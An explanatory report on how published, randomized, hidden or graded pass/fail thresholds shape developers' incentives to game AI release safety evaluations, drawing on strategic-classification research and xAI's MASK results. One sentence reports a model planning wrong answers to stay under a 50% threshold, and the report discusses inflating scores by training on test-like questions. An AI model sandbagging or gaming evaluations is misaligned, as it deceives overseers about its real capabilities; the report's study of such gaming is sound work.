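# Randomized, hidden and graded thresholds as defenses against threshold gaming

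## How a pass/fail line invites gaming, and what each defense changes

Threshold gaming means working to land on the favorable side of a cutoff without improving what the score measures. It can arise wherever a number decides an outcome, such as in university admissions or lending. It can also arise in artificial intelligence, because a finished AI model may have to pass a safety test before it is released.

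Before a company puts a new model on the market, it runs the model through evaluations, which are sets of questions and tasks that measure, for example, how often the model lies or how much it would help someone build a weapon. The simplest way to turn the score into a decision is a threshold (or cutoff), the score at which the decision changes from fail to pass. The evaluator sets the test and the threshold, and may be a regulator, a government institute, a benchmark's owner or a laboratory's own safety team. The developer submits the model and gains if it passes.

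An evaluator worried about gaming has some alternatives to a published, fixed cutoff. It can fix a cutoff and keep it secret (a hidden threshold). It can publish a range, called the band, and draw the cutoff from it at random after the developer submits the model (a randomized threshold). Or it can replace the single cutoff with consequences that change in small steps as the score changes (a graded schedule). A developer deciding whether to game can face the same incentives under all three.

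### How a score gates a release

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, compares the published policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One common element is the capability threshold, a level of ability that would pose severe risk and so calls for new protections. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, went further and made deployment depend on two numerical limits in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 (xAI, 2025). A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model states under pressure to lie with what it states when asked neutrally.

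Benchmark owners also design benchmarks for yes-or-no decisions. *AILuminate* (2025) describes a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that gives a single top-level grade so that people without technical training can answer questions like "Should I release this system?"

Crossing a threshold can have substantial consequences that capability alone does not trigger. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes two releases from April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached the High level in OpenAI's policy, and OpenAI responded with deployment safeguards and a restricted-access program. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on a cyberattack test (six full completions in ten attempts, against two in ten), but it activated no protocol under Anthropic's policy because that policy had no cyber threshold.

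Sometimes a developer benefits from being below the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Extra duties follow from crossing that threshold, so a developer wants to stay under it. The logic is the same with the signs reversed, so the examples below use a test on which a higher score is safer.

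### Why the last point is worth so much

Every pass/fail line is a notch, a point at which a tiny change in score causes a large jump in payoff. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the standard model of how people respond to one. An evaluator publishes a rule, and the people it will be used to judge see it and may then alter their inputs. The paper's example is a school that learns that children from homes with many books do well and starts admitting on the number of books, so parents fill the attic with books that nobody reads. In the model, a person makes the change only if the gain from moving from "rejected" to "accepted" exceeds the money or effort required.

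Two quantities carry the argument. The stakes, V, are what passing is worth to the developer. The gaming cost, c, is what it costs to raise the score by one point without real improvement. Suppose the published line is 80, V is 10 and c is 2 per point. (These numbers, and the sums built on them below, are the report's own arithmetic and come from no source.)

A model that would honestly score 79 needs one more point. The point costs 2 and brings in 10, so the developer clears 8. From 76 the climb costs 8 and still leaves a profit of 2. From 75 it costs 10, which eats the whole gain, and from 74 the developer loses by trying. So every model scoring between 75 and 80 gains by gaming up to 80, and no model below 75 does. The reach of gaming is V/c, here 5 points. Nobody goes on to 81, because that point also costs 2 and buys nothing. (An evaluator who foresees all this can raise the published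 line to allow for it, an option that belongs to the case for fixed thresholds.)

### Cosmetic gains, real gains and lucky ones

Here, c is the cost of a cosmetic gain, which raises the score without making the model safer, such as by training it on the phrasing of known test questions. Real improvement also raises the score but usually costs more.

If a developer may take the test several times and report the best result, the score can also rise without any change to the model. Suppose a model's true score is 78 and each result varies randomly around it with a standard deviation of 2 points. One attempt reaches 80 about 16% of the time, the best of five about 58%, and the best of ten about 82%. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) lists both test preparation and "multiple tries" as ways for a student to raise an admissions score without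 becoming a better student. When a company tests many versions of a model during training and ships the top scorer, the higher score probably reflects some real improvement and some luck.

Real improvement and gaming are hard to tell apart from outside. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that xAI trained the model to be honest and found that its rate of lying fell. We would see that result if the model had really improved, but also if it had become more honest only in situations that resemble the test. Models can also do the gaming themselves. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) quotes a model that planned some wrong answers to stay under a 50% threshold.

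### Do AI safety scores bunch above the line?

If developers respond to a notch, scores should pile up just past it and thin out just short of it, a pattern called bunching. In the example above, the models that would have scored between 75 and 80 would all score exactly 80. A short search turned up no published test for bunching in AI safety scores, which is only weak evidence that none exists. Such a test would need many scores on one benchmark with one known line.

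xAI's MASK results are the nearest thing, since both the line and the scores are public. Lower is better on this scale, and a model has to stay under 0.50. Grok 4 scored 0.43. Grok 4.1 scored 0.49 in the version that reasons before it answers and 0.46 in the version that does not. For Grok 4 Fast, Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue page, gives 0.47 with reasoning and 0.63 without. So three results fall within 0.04 of the line on the good side, while the nearest one on the bad side is far away. It does look like bunching.

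Two more models don't fit this pattern. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework, reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9% and does not mention the one-in-two line. xAI released the model anyway, reasoning that it was a coding tool and unlikely to be widely used as a general assistant. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a rate of 0.27, far below the line, but on a modified version of MASK that may not be comparable.

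Seven scores from one company are weak evidence, particularly when some of them come from two modes of the same model. MASK has 1,000 questions, so a rate near one half has a standard error of about 0.016, and a model at 0.49 is hard to distinguish from one at 0.51. xAI also published its framework together with its first model card, as the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* recounts, so it could have chosen the threshold of one in two after seeing Grok 4's result.

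Missing the line did not stop the release of Grok Code Fast 1, however, which suggests that V, the value of passing, was small. A developer has little reason to game a line that does not block release. xAI (2025) kept both numbers in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* of December 2025. In the version that took effect in June 2026, xAI (2026) still makes evaluations a precondition for release, but the acceptance rule is now an overall judgment with a safety margin and no number.

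Other writing on the subject mostly describes opportunities for gaming. *Beyond Training* relays four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for building a highly capable model while staying under a training-compute threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and using more computation when the model runs. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, classify ways firms might skirt the AI Act through conduct that falls between legal avoidance and evasion. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) asserts without qualification that once a benchmark becomes a compliance target, developers optimize for the test and not for safety, but its examples come from fairness tests, clinical algorithms and reward models, not from release scores.

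Bunching is evidence that developers respond to the line, but even a clear case doesn't show how they respond. A developer that does honest safety work until it reaches 80 and then stops produces the same bunching as one that games the test. Telling the two apart requires other evidence, such as a second, unannounced test. For now, the case for the defenses therefore rests on the incentive to game, not on measured harm.

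### What a random cutoff does to the sum

If V stays at 10 and c at 2, but the evaluator draws the cutoff uniformly from 70 to 90, a model that scores s within that band passes with probability (s − 70)/20. Each extra point raises the chance of passing by 1/20, which is worth 10 × 1/20 = 0.5 to the developer but costs 2, so nobody games. Adding more points does not help, since ten points are worth 5 and cost 20.

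This defense also causes errors. A model with a real score of 78 should fail but passes 40% of the time, and a model at 82 should pass but fails equally often.

Suppose twenty models are spread evenly between 70 and 90. If the evaluator keeps a published line at 80 and ignores gaming, the five models between 75 and 80 pass when they should fail. Under the random cutoff, an average of 2.5 models pass when they should fail and another 2.5 fail when they should pass, so the total number of errors is the same. The random cutoff is still better for an evaluator who fears an unsafe release more than a wrongly blocked one, but a 20-point band is a crude way to reduce unsafe releases.

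It is also far wider than it has to be. With a uniform draw over a band of width w, each point is worth V/w, and gaming stops paying once V/w is no greater than c. That gives the condition:

**w ≥ V/c**

The band must be at least as wide as the reach of gaming under a fixed line. In the example, that reach is 5 points, so the band could run from 77.5 to 82.5. Among the same twenty models, this narrower band produces 1.25 errors on average, split evenly between wrong passes and wrong failures.

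No way of drawing the cutoff avoids the condition. A model at the very bottom of the band has no chance of passing, and if it games its way to the top, it is certain to pass. The net gain is V − c × w, which is positive unless c × w is at least V, whatever the odds in between. An uneven draw makes gaming more worthwhile, because it concentrates the reward in one part of the band.

Braverman and Garg prove a more general version, in which the probability of acceptance may never rise faster than the cost of moving, measured as a fraction of what acceptance is worth. In their smallest example, half the applicants are unqualified and score 1, half are qualified and score 2, and moving from 1 to 2 costs 0.5. Any fixed rule is right half the time, because everyone ends up with the same answer. If the rule accepts only 2s, the unqualified all move up and pass. If the evaluator instead accepts every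 2 and a random half of the 1s, nobody gains by moving, and the evaluator is right 75% of the time.

They also show that, for a broad class of costs, a rule under which nobody games can achieve the best possible efficiency, defined as accuracy minus what qualified candidates spend on gaming. This result fails if the evaluator gives that wasted spending less weight than accuracy, as an evaluator of dangerous models might well do.

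Under this formula, if passing is worth 300 instead of 10, the band must be 150 points wide, but the test has only 100 points. Whether a band that is too narrow still does some good matters for the case for random cutoffs. This example also leaves out gaming costs that rise with effort, which matter for the case for graded consequences.

### Three defenses, one incentive

Now suppose the evaluator fixes the cutoff at 80 but keeps it secret, and the developer thinks every value from 70 to 90 is equally likely. To the developer, a model that scores 78 has a 40% chance of passing, and one more point would add 5 percentage points. The developer's calculation and choice are the same as under the lottery, even though the cutoff is already set and not still to be drawn at random.

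Or suppose the evaluator publishes a graded schedule, where the release a model gets is worth V times what its pass probability would have been. A model at 70 gets nothing, one at 78 gets a release worth 4 (perhaps to a limited set of customers), one at 82 gets a release worth 6, and one at 90 gets the full 10. One more point is again worth 0.5.

In each case the developer's expected payoff at score s is V × P(s), minus what it spent on gaming, where P(s) is the chance of passing or the share of V the developer receives. A risk-neutral developer values a gamble at its average payoff, so it makes the same choice under all three rules, even though they differ in nearly every other respect. The condition w ≥ V/c therefore applies to all three.

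| Rule (V = 10, c = 2) | Worth of one more point at 79 | Model with a real score of 78 | Model with a real score of 82 | What results reveal about the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published line at 80 | 10 | Games to 80 and passes | Passes | Nothing new; the line is public |
| Cutoff drawn from 70–90 | 0.5 | Passes 40% of the time | Passes 60% of the time | Nothing about the next draw |
| Hidden cutoff at 80, with developers expecting 70–90 | 0.5, while the belief lasts | Fails | Passes | Each one narrows the range |
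| Graded schedule over 70–90 | 0.5 | Gets 4 out of 10 | Gets 6 out of 10 | Nothing new; the schedule is public |

### Where the defenses come apart

In this table, the hidden cutoff prevents gaming and still gives both models the right result, because the cutoff really is at 80 and only the developer is unsure of it. This benefit lasts only as long as the developer's uncertainty. Suppose a developer sees one model fail at 78 and another pass at 82. The range where the developer thinks the cutoff could be then shrinks from 20 points to 4, which is less than V/c. Each point in the range is now worth 2.5, so gaming is worthwhile again after two results. Hardt and colleagues object to secrecy because an outsider can often work out a rule from its outcomes. Past results don't reveal the next cutoff if the evaluator draws a new random one for every submission, and a graded schedule doesn't depend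 on secrecy.

The evaluator also can't control what developers believe about a hidden cutoff, which is a further weakness. If they all guess 80 because it is a round number, they never had a wide range in mind.

A cautious developer prefers a sure half-release to an even chance of a full one. Suppose it values the sure half-release at 7 and a full release at 10. This preference hardly matters under a random or hidden cutoff, because half-releases never happen and each point still adds the same probability of a full release (assuming the developer counts gaming costs separately from the prize). It does matter under a graded schedule. In the narrowest band, from 77.5 to 82.5, climbing from the bottom to the middle is worth 7 to this developer and costs 5, so it games. A graded schedule for cautious developers therefore needs a wider band or a gentler slope at the bottom.

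The defenses also differ in how they treat individual models. Under the lottery, two models with identical scores can get opposite results, and a model at 78 can be released while a model at 82 is withheld. A hidden cutoff treats equal scores equally, but developers don't know in advance what score to aim for. The graded schedule involves neither luck nor secrecy, but it always gives a partial release to the model at 78, which ought to fail.

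All three defenses share a serious drawback. The notch at 80 rewards real safety work as well as gaming, so flattening it weakens both incentives. Suppose gaming is impossible and real improvement costs 3 per point. Under the published line, the developer of a model at 78 would spend 6 on real improvement to gain 10. Under any of the defenses with a 20-point band, the same two points are worth 1, so the developer leaves the model as it is.

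This holds for any numbers where real improvement costs more per point than gaming, because a reward too small to cover the cost of gaming is then also too small to cover the cost of real improvement. A flatter rule does reward low-cost improvements over a wider range. If real work cost only 0.4 per point, a developer starting at 70 or above would keep improving the model up to 90, whereas a fixed line gives no reward for going past 80. But a developer that can improve a model for less than it costs to fake the improvement has no reason to fake it under either rule. Braverman and Garg assume throughout that changing a score never changes actual qualifications, so their measure of efficiency does not count the loss of real improvement.

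## The case for a published, fixed threshold

Supporters of a published line doubt that a secret rule stays secret. Outsiders may infer it from results or, as Hardt and colleagues note, learn it through a leak. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, give the example of SCHUFA, a secret credit-scoring algorithm in Germany that a crowdsourced project tried to reverse-engineer with data collected from the public. The law also sometimes requires disclosure, as Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2021) point out in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*. An evaluator that relies on secrecy may therefore find that developers know a rule it designed on the assumption that they wouldn't. On this view, it does better to publish the rule at the start and to choose one that still gives the right answers after everyone has gamed it.

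### Setting the line above the standard

In Hardt and colleagues' model, the evaluator first publishes a rule and must stick to it. It tries to maximize the share of people it sorts correctly, judged by their inputs before any gaming. Both sides know the cost of each change to the inputs, so the evaluator can work out how people will respond to any rule and choose the one that sorts best after they respond.

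In an example from Braverman and Garg, scores run from 1 to 100, and anyone at 50 or above is qualified. Passing is worth 1, minus 1/3 for each point gained by gaming. If the evaluator publishes a threshold of 50, people at 48 and 49 come out ahead by 1/3 and 2/3 if they game their scores up to 50, so they pass when they should fail. If it publishes 52, someone at 49 would need three extra points, which would cancel the whole benefit of passing, so they don't game. People at 50 and 51 still benefit from gaming their scores up to 52, so they pass, and everyone gets the right result even though some people are still gaming.

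The burden of this accuracy falls on the qualified people at 50 and 51. With a threshold at 50 and no gaming, they would have passed without spending anything, but now they must spend 2/3 and 1/3 respectively to show that they are qualified. Braverman and Garg call the total that qualified people spend in this way the cost of strategy. With one person at each score, it is 1, the value of a single pass.

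An older measure, social burden, counts the least that each qualified person would have to spend to pass, whether or not they spend it. The two measures differ if the evaluator raises the threshold too far. With the threshold at 53, the person at 50 would have to spend 1 to pass and gives up. Social burden includes that 1, but the cost of strategy includes nothing for this person, whose loss of a deserved pass appears only as an error in the accuracy figure.

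The same move works in the example with a true standard of 80, stakes of 10 and a gaming cost of 2 per point. Developers will pay for at most 5 points of gaming, so the evaluator publishes a threshold of 85. All models above 80, and only those, can then pass at a cost their developers will accept. Of twenty models spread evenly between 70 and 90, none gets the wrong result, whereas the narrowest workable random band produces 1.25 errors on average. However, the developers of the five models between 80 and 85 spend about 25 in total on cosmetic gains, two and a half times the value of one release. An evaluator that cares much more about errors than about developers' money should prefer the raised threshold. The evaluator also has no reason to abandon the threshold later, because it still gives the right results after developers have responded to it.

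These sums assume that every developer games when gaming pays. Suppose the developer of a model at 81 refuses to, and real improvement costs 3 per point. It would have to spend 12 to win 10, so a model that is safe enough stays off the market, while a rival with the same score gets through by gaming. I think this is a more serious objection to raised lines than the wasted money, since a safety regime should presumably encourage developers who don't game.

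### Finding the line when costs are complicated

The problem is easiest when a rule uses a single score and every point costs the same to gain, but most rules weigh several features, each with its own cost. Hardt and colleagues solve this harder case for "separable" costs, where each position has a cost, moving up costs the difference between the two positions, and moving down is free. Going from 50 books to 100, for instance, costs the price of 50 more books. Anyone who can reach some acceptable position can also reach the least costly one, so the evaluator loses nothing by using a single cutoff on cost. To find that cutoff, the evaluator tries each candidate on a sample of people whose true quality it knows, assumes that everyone who can reach the cutoff will do so, and keeps the one with the fewest errors. With enough examples, this method gets as close as the evaluator wants to the best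 possible accuracy.

Finding the best rule is much harder for other kinds of cost. Hardt and colleagues prove that for costs in general, even approximating the best rule closely is NP-hard, even if the evaluator already knows who is qualified. No efficient method therefore exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

They also tested what happens when the evaluator misjudges the costs. They built a rule using one set of costs and 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Half of the reviews were spam. They then simulated spammers who responded according to a different set of costs. The rule beat a standard classifier that ignores gaming, even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were quite inaccurate. The researchers chose the costs by hand and calculated how spammers would respond, so the test shows that the method tolerates a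 bad estimate of costs, but not how an evaluator would get a good one.

### The price of opacity

An evaluator might try to have it both ways, by designing a rule that survives gaming and then keeping it private as an extra precaution. Ghalme and colleagues studied this combination. They define the price of opacity as

**error when people respond to their guess of the rule − error when they respond to the rule itself**

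where error is the share of people the evaluator sorts wrongly. A positive price means that secrecy made the results worse.

Hiding the threshold can do a lot of harm even when developers guess it closely. Suppose the evaluator secretly sets the raised line at 85, and every developer guesses 84. The developer of a safe model at 82 raises its score to 84 and stops, because further points seem useless, and the model fails by one point. The developer of a safe model at 84.5 thinks it has already passed and does nothing, so it fails too. All five safe models between 80 and 85 fail, although the guessed and actual lines give different results only for scores between 84 and 85. A guess of 84.9 would do the same damage. Guessing too high is less harmful. If developers guess 86, those with models above 81 raise their scores to 86 and pass, and only those with models between 80 and 81 give up.

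Small errors grow in this way because people gaming the threshold all move to just past where they believe it is, which is where the guess and the truth differ. Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy must reduce accuracy if it changes the outcome for more than twice as many people as the published rule misclassifies. A changed outcome improves accuracy only if it corrects one of the published rule's mistakes, so if there are more than twice as many changes as mistakes to correct, most of the changes must be new mistakes.

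They first simulated a population whose scores follow a bell curve, with the top half qualified. When people saw only a few examples of past decisions, the price of opacity was about 50 percentage points. It levelled off at about 30 points after roughly 100 examples, by which time people's guesses were almost exactly right. These figures are high partly because gaming was easy in the simulation. The robust line therefore had to sit two standard deviations above the true standard, so nearly every qualified person had to game to pass.

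The second experiment used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. The researchers trained Hardt and colleagues' robust rule on six features that an applicant could change, such as available credit and the number of credit inquiries. Each simulated applicant saw the features and results of a random sample of other applicants, estimated the rule from that sample, and changed their own features to satisfy the estimate. When applicants knew the rule, it was about as accurate as an ordinary classifier on data without gaming. When they had to estimate it from small samples, accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 examples each, the loss was still about 4 points. At that sample size, most applicants changed their features in the right direction, but many did not change them enough to reach the threshold.

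Creditworthy applicants with few examples to learn from suffered most, and the hidden rule turned down roughly half of those whom the open rule would have approved. Ghalme and colleagues also used Prosper's social network to trace individual cases, assuming that people learn from their friends and from friends of friends. One user would have been approved if she had changed nothing, but nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, altered her application and lost the loan. A laboratory submitting its first model to a secret test would be in a similar position.

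Applicants can protect themselves by aiming higher than they think the threshold requires. In another simulation, applicants closed most of the gap with about 1,000 examples and an extra margin worth 10% of the most they were willing to spend. AI developers would have far fewer results to learn from.

### When secrecy helps

The loan experiment measures one kind of secrecy, where the evaluator raises the threshold because it expects people to game, then hides it so that they can't game accurately. An evaluator that planned to keep its threshold secret could leave it at 80. If developers were then too unsure of the threshold to game at all, every model would get the right result, as in the earlier example of a hidden cutoff. Ghalme and colleagues show that an evaluator who knows how people will guess can again learn a good rule, but an evaluator that hides its rule usually doesn't know what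 people believe the rule is.

In their model, secrecy can turn a pass into a failure but never the reverse, because anyone who passes by following a guess could also have passed by following the published rule. For safety tests, this means that keeping a rule secret never releases an unsafe system that the same rule would have stopped if published. The only harm from secrecy is that some good candidates fail. That is a strong argument for openness in lending, but a weaker one where a wrongful release could do far more harm than a wrongful refusal.

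Sometimes the failures fall mainly on people who should fail. Ghalme and colleagues simulated a population drawn from two overlapping bell curves, and the price of opacity was clearly negative and stayed negative as the guesses improved. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, accept that transparency can help the evaluator but deny that full disclosure is always best. In their approach, the evaluator chooses the rule and how much of it to disclose together, so it can leave part of the rule ambiguous.

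### Hidden rules that keep changing

An evaluator that judges a long series of candidates can revise its rule after each mistake. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, asked how many more mistakes it makes if it hides the current rule. In their model, candidates see all past rules, as students see last year's admission cutoffs, and respond to a weighted average of them. The weight is multiplied by a factor γ for each step into the past, so candidates respond almost only to the most recent past rule when γ is near 0 and give older rules more weight as γ approaches 1.

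Hiding the current rule can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Even after the evaluator finds the right rule, candidates keep aiming at what the old rules rewarded. The evaluator therefore keeps making mistakes until candidates' memory of the old rules fades, which takes about 1/(1 − γ) rounds.

In other cases the multiplier is the largest number of different candidates who could all disguise themselves as the same one. When the rule is secret, candidates with no chance of passing may guess wrongly and alter their features. The evaluator then can't tell what a rejected candidate originally looked like, so it learns little from rejecting a good one. Shao and colleagues find the same multiplier under a published rule if hopeless candidates change their features anyway.

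These worst-case results assume that a perfect rule exists, that the evaluator doesn't randomize, and that candidates arrive in the most damaging order and break ties in the most damaging way. They also depend on the rule changing. If an evaluator keeps one cutoff forever, the average of its past rules is the current rule, and candidates in this model know it exactly. The results are therefore an argument against revising a secret rule often, but have little bearing on a cutoff that stays both secret and fixed.

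### What a raised line requires

The evaluator has to know V/c to raise the threshold by the right amount. If it publishes 85 on the assumption that passing is worth 10, and passing is really worth 20, gaming adds up to 10 points and every model above 75 can pass. If passing is worth only 4, gaming adds at most 2 points, and safe models between 80 and 83 fail. Developers know their own stakes and costs better than the evaluator does, and they have a reason to mislead it, because it will set a lower threshold if they seem to gain less from gaming.

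One line also can't suit developers who differ. A large laboratory with stakes of 20 and a small one with stakes of 4 would need lines at 90 and 82. Sundaram and colleagues drop the usual assumption that everyone values passing equally, and ask whether an evaluator can still learn the best rule from examples. It can for rules that add up weighted features, provided that the same change is equally difficult for everyone. If the difficulty varies from case to case, their measure of how many examples the evaluator needs can become infinite, even with only two features. Even if the evaluator can learn the best rule, that rule may still work poorly, as it does for the two laboratories.

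The scale also needs enough room above the standard for the published line. With stakes of 300 and a gaming cost of 2, the evaluator would have to publish a line at 230 on a 100-point test. In Braverman and Garg's example, the evaluator requires more books as books get cheaper, until the required number no longer fits in a person's study. Some AI safety limits have little room to tighten. xAI's 2025 limit of 1 in 20 restricted questions answered could fall by at most five percentage points before it reached zero.

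When gaming takes no money or effort, no fixed threshold works, because every developer can reach any score that one of them can reach. Braverman and Garg show that a randomized rule can sometimes separate candidates even then. AI release tests may be close to this case. A large laboratory can probably train a model on test-like questions for a tiny fraction of what a release would earn, and gaming could then lift a score from the bottom of the scale to the top. An evaluator can still publish the cutoff while keeping the questions private, which is one way to make it harder to gain points without real improvement.

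## The case for hiding the cutoff or the scoring weights

A safety evaluation often covers several things, such as honesty and the refusal of dangerous requests. A developer that knows how much each counts can work on whichever is easiest to improve and neglect the rest. The main argument for secrecy is that people who don't know what will be rewarded have a reason to spread their effort.

Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole field if they couldn't know which part the examination would cover. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) cite his argument in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*. They also cite Bevan and Hood, who called in 2004 for more randomness in how England's National Health Service assessed its organizations, because some had gamed the published indicators. American law schools also gamed the *U.S. News* rankings,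 whose weights were public. Some cut their full-time enrolment to raise median test scores, and some created make-work jobs for their own graduates to raise employment figures.

These cases show that people game published formulas, but not that keeping the formulas secret would have done more good than harm. Ederer and colleagues built a model to find out when it does.

### Why uncertainty balances effort

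In the model, an employer hires a worker for two tasks and measures the output of each with some error. Half of all workers find task 1 easier and half find task 2 easier, and only the worker knows which one is easier for them. Effort on the harder task is λ times as burdensome, where λ is greater than 1. The employer wants both tasks done and pays a fixed sum plus a rate per unit of output.

If the employer publishes equal rates, every worker does only the task they find easier, however small the difference. The employer could correct this by paying more for the harder task, but it doesn't know which task each worker finds harder. Suppose λ is 1.25. A contract that pays 25% more for task 2 makes workers who prefer task 1 willing to do both. Workers who prefer task 2 like this contract even more, so they take it and do only task 2. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published contracts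 of this kind can get both types of worker to do both tasks.

Their alternative is to choose between two pay formulas by coin toss. The formulas are identical except that one pays the higher rate for task 1 and the other pays it for task 2. The worker has to divide their effort before learning which formula applies.

In a simple case, a coin toss decides which of two tasks pays 1 per unit of effort, and the other pays nothing. A worker who puts ten units into one task earns either 10 or 0, while one who puts five into each earns 5 for certain. The average is 5 either way, so a worker who cares only about the average puts everything into the easier task. A risk-averse worker prefers a sure 5 to an even chance of 10 or nothing, and will accept some extra effort to get that certainty by splitting effort between the tasks.

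The worker stops a little short of an even split, because close to the middle a small tilt toward the easier task saves effort and adds almost no risk. Ederer and colleagues derive the size of the tilt:

**gap in effort = ln[(λ − k)/(1 − kλ)] / [rβ(1 − k)]**

Here r is the worker's risk aversion, β is the pay rate for the favored task, and k is the other task's pay rate as a share of β. When the other task pays nothing, k is 0 and the gap is ln λ/(rβ), so doubling the worker's risk aversion halves the gap. Doubling β also halves it, because more money then depends on the coin flip.

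The formula applies only if the worker does some of both tasks, which requires k to be below 1/λ. If λ is 1.25, k must be below 0.8. Otherwise, even the pay formula that favors the harder task offers too small a premium to make up for the extra effort, and the worker does only the easier task. Hiding the weights therefore doesn't change the worker's behavior if the weights can vary only a little.

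### What the uncertainty costs

A risk-averse worker demands higher average pay when pay is uncertain, so an employer who randomizes which task to reward must pay more. Part of this extra cost comes from the coin toss that picks the task, and it shrinks as the worker splits effort more evenly between the two tasks. The rest comes from measurement error. Independent errors partly cancel out when the employer pays equally for both tasks, but not when it pays for only one. When the tasks are almost equally hard and the errors are independent, switching from equal rates to a single paid task doubles the variance that measurement error adds to pay, for the same total effort.

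Ederer and colleagues show that a published contract is better than the coin toss if the employer knows which task the worker finds easier, if the worker isn't risk-averse enough to do both tasks under the coin toss, or if the employer doesn't care enough about balance. If the employer does value balance enough, the coin toss is better when the two tasks differ only slightly in difficulty, when the worker is very risk-averse and output is measured precisely, or when measurement error is small or affects both tasks alike. In the limit of each case, the employer does as well as if it could see which task each worker prefers.

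The employer doesn't even need to bind itself to a coin. If it chooses the formula after seeing the output, workers balance their effort still more, because the task they neglected is the one the employer will want to reward. (The formula that rewards the weaker task more costs the employer less.)

Ederer and colleagues acknowledge a significant limit to their result, which is that they consider only pay that rises in a straight line with output. If the employer could publish a contract of any shape, it could replace the gamble with a certain payment that the worker values equally. Because the worker dislikes risk, this payment would cost less than the gamble does on average. They set such contracts aside as too complicated to describe and understand. Their case for opacity is therefore a case against simple published formulas, and it weakens where a published rule can reward balance and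 still be easy to follow.

### Choosing what to reveal

An evaluator can also disclose part of its rule. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, study an evaluator that announces a set of possible rules, which must include the true one. Candidates start with shared beliefs about how likely each rule is. They discard the rules outside this set, then choose how to respond by weighing their chance of passing against the effort required.

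In one of their examples, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and candidates at 1.9 or above are qualified. Candidates gain 1 by passing and lose 1 for each point they add to their score by gaming. The best published cutoff is 2. Everyone above 1 games their score to reach 2, so the 45% of candidates between 1 and 1.9 pass when they should fail, and accuracy is 55%.

Now suppose the evaluator keeps the cutoff at 2 but says only that it is either 1.8 or 2, and candidates think there is a 90% chance it is 1.8. A candidate at 1.5 games up to 1.8 and fails, because gaming the remaining 0.2 isn't worth a gain of only 0.1 in the chance of passing. A candidate at 1.95 needs only another 0.05, which is worth the same gain, and so games up to 2 and passes. Everyone above 1.9 reasons the same way, and the evaluator gets every case right.

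This perfect score depends on leaving the candidates' mistaken belief about the cutoff uncorrected. If they thought 2 was nine times as likely as 1.8, everyone above 1 would game up to 2, and accuracy would drop back to 55%. The candidates also learn nothing from the announcement, since they already considered 1.8 and 2 the only possible cutoffs.

Announcing a range can work even if developers consider every cutoff in it equally likely. In the earlier test, where the true standard is 80 and the reach of gaming is 5 points, the evaluator could secretly set the cutoff at 80 and announce that it lies between 80 and 86. With that belief, no developer games, and every model gets the right result. Unlike a published cutoff of 85, this rule doesn't block the honest developer of a model at 81.

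But developers might ask why the evaluator chose that range. If an evaluator wants to pass models above 80 and announces that its cutoff is between 80 and 86, the cutoff is probably 80. Once developers infer this, they can act as if the cutoff were public, and those with models at 75 or above will game their scores up to it. The candidates in Cohen and colleagues' model don't make this inference. They eliminate the excluded rules and keep the relative odds of the others unchanged. That assumption may be reasonable for loan applicants, but an AI laboratory with a policy team would probably consider why the evaluator chose the range.

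Cohen and colleagues prove that finding the best announcement is NP-hard when candidates may hold any beliefs, but they solve the problem for candidates who consider all cutoffs equally likely.

### Why total secrecy isn't best either

Hikri and Rosenfeld's model does not assign probabilities to the possible rules. Candidates see the set of possible rules, assume the worst, and alter their features only if satisfying every rule in the set is worth the effort. The evaluator no longer has to know what candidates believe, but it must be right in assuming that they will make the effort to guarantee a pass rather than take a chance.

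Hiding only the cutoff accomplishes little in this setting. Candidates plan for the worst case, which is always the highest cutoff in the range. If the true cutoff is 80 and the range runs up to 83, cautious developers aim for 83, and only those with models above 78 can reach it. Gaming then extends 2 points below the true cutoff instead of 5, just as it would if the cutoff were public and gaming cost 5 per point. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that this equivalence holds in general. A hidden cutoff can discourage gaming, but it can't make the rule more accurate than it would be if nobody gamed.

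Hiding the scoring weights, or announcing several possible exams, can separate candidates in a way that no single weighted sum could. In one example, a firm tells applicants that its coding interview will test either problem-solving or algorithms. An applicant who is strong at both will pass either way. An applicant who is strong at only one must learn the other to be sure of passing, and may decide that this takes too much effort. The evaluator still applies one weighted sum in the end, but applicants who want to be sure of passing must satisfy every sum it might use.

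In a test on artificial data where no straight line divides the qualified from the unqualified, a published rule that anticipated gaming was right 88.4% of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.5% with two possible rules and 99.2% with three.

Partial secrecy helps the evaluator because some qualified people who start on the wrong side of the line can move far enough to satisfy every possible rule, while unqualified people can't. Under total secrecy nobody moves, so the evaluator can't use movement to tell the two groups apart. In another simulation, the effort qualified people needed to be sure of passing first fell as the evaluator added possible rules, then rose moderately.

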